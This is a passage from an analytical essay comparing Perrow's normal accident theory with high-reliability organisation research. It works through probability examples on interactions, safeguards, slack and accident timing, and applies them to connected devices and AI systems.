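The strongest form of the argument doesn't require careless operators or faulty parts. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow on Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators." The argument also requires only a few of the interactions to be harmful. Suppose a building has 50 devices, which make 1,225 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of interacting harmfully. The chance of at least one harmful pair is 71%, and with 100 devices it is 99%. A monitor added to watch all 50 devices could interact with any of them, which adds 50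 more pairs.

Recent failures fit parts of this argument. During the AWS outage, an automatic failover removed healthy machines from service, and during the Iberian blackout, the voltage rose too fast for operators to do much. But a few cases don't show that the premises hold for every connected system.

### Restricting interactions and removing hazards

Designers can limit how many interactions are possible. If they divide the 50 devices into five groups of ten and connect the groups only through one gateway device each, the number of pairs that can interact falls from 1,225 to 235, and the chance of at least one harmful pair falls from 71% to 21%. Air traffic control similarly limits and controls handoffs between sectors.

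The calculation assumes that groups are connected only through the gateways, but heat can pass through a concrete floor and bypass them. A forgotten setting in a data network can also leave a route open, as it did at the Polish heating plant.

Designers can also protect against an outcome without knowing which interaction will cause it, as they do with a heater's thermal cut-out. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on applying system safety to AI, describes the general method. Engineers identify hazardous states, as in STPA, then either redesign the system so that those states cannot occur or add controls that return it to normal.

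*System safety* (2018) gives an example from nuclear plants, where radioactive solutions can start an accidental chain reaction if too much comes together. If the containers' design keeps them from being placed close together, such a reaction becomes virtually impossible, whatever mistake a worker or a computer makes. This method still requires somebody to recognise the hazard in advance, and the designers of the rental cars' anti-theft device did not think of ferries.

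Even a harmful interaction need not be serious. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow's chart covers only the likelihood of an accident, not its consequences. A bakery may have a complicated production process, but it will not release a toxic cloud. Replacing a dangerous chemical with a harmless one can therefore make a plant safer even if the number of interactions stays the same.

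### Slack and simple safeguards

Tight coupling is partly a design choice. Perrow classified space missions as tightly coupled, but Leveson and colleagues reply that spacecraft engineers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. A grid company can't slow down a voltage dip that lasts 50 milliseconds, but it can leave more time between its attempts to reconnect a damaged line. Longer gaps might have kept Virginia's data centres on the grid in 2024.

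Slack costs money, and people may use it up later. If the energy manager in the office building keeps demand 10% below the ceiling, the owner may eventually decide the margin is wasteful and connect more equipment.

Perrow's premise about safeguards is strongest for redundancy, the use of duplicate components. The space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets had backup rubber seals in case the primary seals failed. In 1986 a primary seal failed, which led its backup to fail, and the shuttle broke apart. The backup had also made managers more confident about launching in cold weather. Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that redundancy adds complexity and encourages risk-taking.

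But they don't accept that what is true of redundancy is true of all safeguards. Plugs that fit only the right sockets, for example, prevent wiring mistakes without adding anything that can interact. A safeguard that does add interactions can still be worthwhile. Suppose a heater has a 1 in 100 chance of dangerous overheating each year, and a cut-out prevents 99% of these cases but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of some new accident. The total risk falls to 2 in 10,000, one-fiftieth of the original. The cut-out would increase the total risk only if its chance of causing a new accident were above 99 in 10,000.

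The four premises therefore describe some designs well and others badly, which is a problem for Perrow because he classified whole industries. He also acknowledged, in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues reproduce, that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was "from a rough idea of the frequency of system accidents" in it. If he did, the chart cannot also explain why tightly coupled industries have more accidents.

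According to Leveson and colleagues, the chart also predicts accidents poorly. It puts nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous corner, but when they wrote, no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident and commercial flying was remarkably safe. Mining ranks fairly low on the chart but has a long history of deaths. Their other counterexample, chemical plants, is less convincing because they count these plants as manufacturing, which Perrow considered low-risk, even though he had separately analysed normal accidents in the chemical industry.

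### Organisations with few accidents

Other researchers began with organisations that did dangerous work and had good safety records. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and their colleagues studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. They called these high-reliability organisations and looked for what they had in common.

Weick and colleagues listed five habits: the staff worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from trouble, and defer to experience. On the carriers, at least three people controlled the setting of the arresting gear, which stops an aircraft as it lands. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing.

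The sailor's authority is a counterexample to one of Perrow's arguments. Perrow held that tight coupling requires central control, because actions have to fit together, while complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement, and that no organisation can do both. High-reliability researchers reply, in Williams and Yampolskiy's summary, that an organisation can set goals centrally through training and a shared culture while leaving individual decisions to local staff. La Porte, a high-reliability researcher, still thought that studies of normal accidents could help correct managers' unrealistic assumptions about the systems they run.

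In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the optimistic view against the record of US nuclear forces. These forces had strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid accidents, but Sagan found a long series of near misses. Early-warning satellites, airborne bombers and command posts depended on one another so closely that small technical faults or operator errors could cause major false alarms. He also argued that backup equipment could make accidents more likely by adding complexity.

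Leveson and colleagues point out that these near misses could mean either that the world was lucky or that the protections were so robust that something always stopped the accident. A small number of near misses is too little evidence to tell which. If there were 20 and the last protection held every time, its failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would be alarming for a nuclear weapon.

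High-reliability research has a different weakness. The researchers chose organisations for their good records, so their sample left out any with the same habits and a poor record. The carriers and air traffic control also had unusual advantages. Their technology changed slowly, their staff understood it almost completely, and safety was either their purpose or easy to put first. The researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences.

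Most organisations have to produce something besides safety. Before the Columbia accident, NASA gave its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station, despite official statements that safety came first. Hospitals cannot simply cancel risky work, because withholding treatment is often dangerous too. *Safety III* (2026), which compares high-reliability practices with a systems approach, notes that health care has made limited progress in preventing harm to patients despite efforts since 1999. Hospitals may have adopted high-reliability practices only partly, so this limited progress does not prove that the practices fail.

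### Reliability and safety

Leveson and colleagues' main objection is that both camps confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A component can meet a dangerous specification, as the Mars lander's software did when it shut down the engines too early.

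Reliability and safety are different properties. A chemical plant that meets every production target but poisons its neighbours is reliable and unsafe, while a plant that never opens is unreliable but harms nobody. Engineers calculated that reactors of the Chernobyl type would run for an average of 10,000 years between failures, but that figure covers component failures, not dangerous combinations of working components and human decisions.

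High-reliability researchers tended to assume that an organisation is safe if every person and part performs reliably. Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow made a similar mistake by defining an accident as a failure in a subsystem or the whole system. Duplicating parts and training staff can reduce random failures, but neither will resolve a conflict between two correct rules.

The distinction also limits what local judgement can achieve. A sailor who aborts a landing on a carrier is almost always right, because there is usually plenty of empty sky around the ship. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off their landings have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Each pilot had avoided one hazard but lacked the information to avoid the other. Virginia's data centres had the same problem when they disconnected from the grid at the same time to protect their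 own computers. In such cases somebody has to redesign the procedures for the whole system.

### Inevitable over what period?

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by considering time. As Williams and Yampolskiy recount, they used the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice of cheese and each weakness is a hole. The holes move and change shape, so eventually they line up and an accident gets through. But this may take far longer than anyone plans to run the system, so Shrivastava and colleagues concluded that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes."

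If the probability of an accident is *p* each year and the years are independent, the probability of at least one accident in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Annual probability | Chance of an accident in 30 years | Time until the chance reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 26% | About 300 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | About 300,000 years |

If either system runs forever, an accident is inevitable. Over the 30 years that a building might keep its equipment, the chance of an accident is about one in four for the first system and about one in 3,300 for the second. Calling both accidents inevitable leaves out this difference, which matters to the owner.

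The number of systems matters as much as the number of years. If 10,000 independent buildings each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident per year, the chance of at least one accident among them in 30 years is 95%. A regulator should therefore expect an accident, even though each owner can reasonably ignore the risk. If all 10,000 buildings depend on one cloud service, their accidents are no longer independent, and there may be decades without any before thousands happen on the same night.

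The annual probability of an accident may also rise. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) says that engineers had documented damage to the shuttle's seals for years before Challenger. Every flight that survived the damage made the next one easier to approve. If an annual risk of 1 in 100,000 doubled every three years, the 30-year risk would be 3.9% instead of 0.03%.

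Shrivastava and colleagues included such changes in their account by drawing on the idea of practical drift, in which staff gradually stop following written procedures because their own methods are more efficient. For example, caretakers on different floors of the office building might change the heaters' fallback settings to deal with complaints. This does no harm while the floors operate separately. But in a winter power shortage, the floors may have to share a limited supply according to the manual, and the heaters no longer behave as it describes. In this account, high-reliability research explains how an organisation resists drift, and Perrow's theory explains what happens when a system that has drifted suddenly becomes tightly coupled again.

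Perrow rejected this reconciliation. According to *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a rejoinder by Shrivastava and colleagues, he insisted that normal accidents result from a system's own characteristics, whatever its staff do, and that a system's complexity and coupling do not depend on how long it has been running. He is right that a fixed design does not become more complex with age. But even if the annual risk stays constant, the chance of at least one accident increases the longer a system runs, and software updates and new devices change a network's design.

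### Networks without a single operator

An aircraft carrier has one chain of command, which can train the whole crew and stop all flights. Many decisioning networks have no single authority with those powers. In Virginia, the line owner, the data-centre companies and the grid operator each had their own rules, and an excellent safety culture at any one of them would not have revealed how the rules would interact.

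Such problems are older than smart devices. Leveson and colleagues cite safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's analysis of the Zeebrugge ferry accident. Different people had made decisions about the ship, harbour, cargo, passengers, timetable and the ship's operation without knowing how their choices might combine. Each choice may have been sensible for the person who made it.

Commercial aviation suggests that a connected system can be safe without a single operator. Airlines, manufacturers, airports and air traffic controllers are separate organisations, but together they have achieved a very low accident rate. They share rules, ways to report incidents and independent investigators who publish their findings. These institutions can weaken. Barkett and colleagues note that Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX that the US regulator was supposed to oversee, but still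 recommend similar investigators and anonymous reporting for AI. NERC already investigates grid disturbances and publishes the results, but a resident whose heater makes a window open has no obvious place to report it.

In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, Maas (2018) applied Perrow's theory to AI, including systems connected to the Internet of Things. He argued that many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation, because they act quickly and are hard to understand. The companies that build them also have goals other than safety, and competition encourages them to take risks.

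Maas's most useful addition is that high-reliability organisations learn from near misses, but nobody may know what a near miss looks like in a trained model. If such a model almost selects the wrong valve setting, its log may look the same as on any other day. Maas also warned that monitors, fail-safes and automatic tripwires add parts that can fail unnoticed, and that people who trust these safeguards may take more risks.

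Maas made two exceptions. The risk is lower if people act on the AI's output slowly enough to catch errors. Companies may also share what they learn if all of them want a system to be safe, as in transport or critical infrastructure. He suggested limiting AI's speed and autonomy outside its intended setting, using a variety of designs, and sharing incident reports, but called these proposals largely speculative. His paper supports the claim that many AI systems have the features in Perrow's theory. But it gives no accident rates, so its claim that large cascading errors are inevitable leaves the time frame unclear, as Perrow's does.

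Later authors have mostly used the theory to choose precautions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes up Maas's list and recommends limiting how far AI becomes part of important social functions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) accepts that accidents are hard to avoid and says organisations should focus on stopping them from cascading into catastrophes. That goal is more practical than preventing every accident. Compartments and local fallbacks can help achieve it even when nobody foresaw the initial failure.

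*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious about the theory, saying that applying Perrow to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the interactions that matter there. It also observes that dividing responsibility can improve safety if each party has a clear role and the power to intervene. Divided responsibility becomes dangerous when no party is responsible for an important activity. This distinction fits the contrast between aviation and the smart home better than a general rule that networks without a single operator are unsafe.

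### The data that would settle the question

Leveson and colleagues say the dispute has been argued through concepts and illustrative examples. Their own comparison of industries has limited value because a mine and an aircraft differ in much more than coupling. Barkett and colleagues say the three disasters they studied show how organisations drift towards failure, "not how often they end in failure".

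A better test would compare accident rates for connected and unconnected versions of the same equipment, adjusted for how much people use each version. Suppose that in one year there are 30 fires among 1 million connected heaters and 60 among 4 million unconnected ones. The connected heaters have twice the fire rate, at 3 per 100,000 instead of 1.5, even though the unconnected ones cause more fires in total.

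Incident databases usually record reported failures but not how many similar systems ran without trouble. If reports double while use triples, the rate of reported failures falls by a third. In 2021 Williams and Yampolskiy found 92 incidents in the AI Incident Database and judged that eight involved some malicious intent. They concluded that accidents are far more common than malice if the reports are representative, but the database includes only failures that somebody noticed and reported.

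Judging the cause is also difficult. Scott and Yampolskiy call a failure accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it and negligent if somebody could. Perrow's theory needs a similar distinction, but Scott and Yampolskiy count cause among their subjective categories. They labelled the 2010 flash crash both accidental and malicious, and preventable only with great difficulty.

Even the heater comparison could be misleading. Connected heaters may be newer and have better cut-outs, or their owners may turn them on remotely when nobody is home. A manufacturer could avoid this by selling identical heaters and enabling the network connection in a random half. If fires occur at 1 per 100,000 heaters a year without a connection and 2 per 100,000 with one, researchers would need about 70 fires in total, or roughly 2.3 million heaters of each kind observed for a year, to have an 80% chance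 of detecting the difference.

This calculation assumes that the fires are independent, but a faulty update that starts 50 fires in one night is a single event. Comparing individual heaters would also miss some of the harm that connection causes. If connected heaters overload the local grid, homes with unconnected heaters lose power as well, so both groups look equally affected. To measure that harm, researchers would have to compare many whole buildings or districts over many years.
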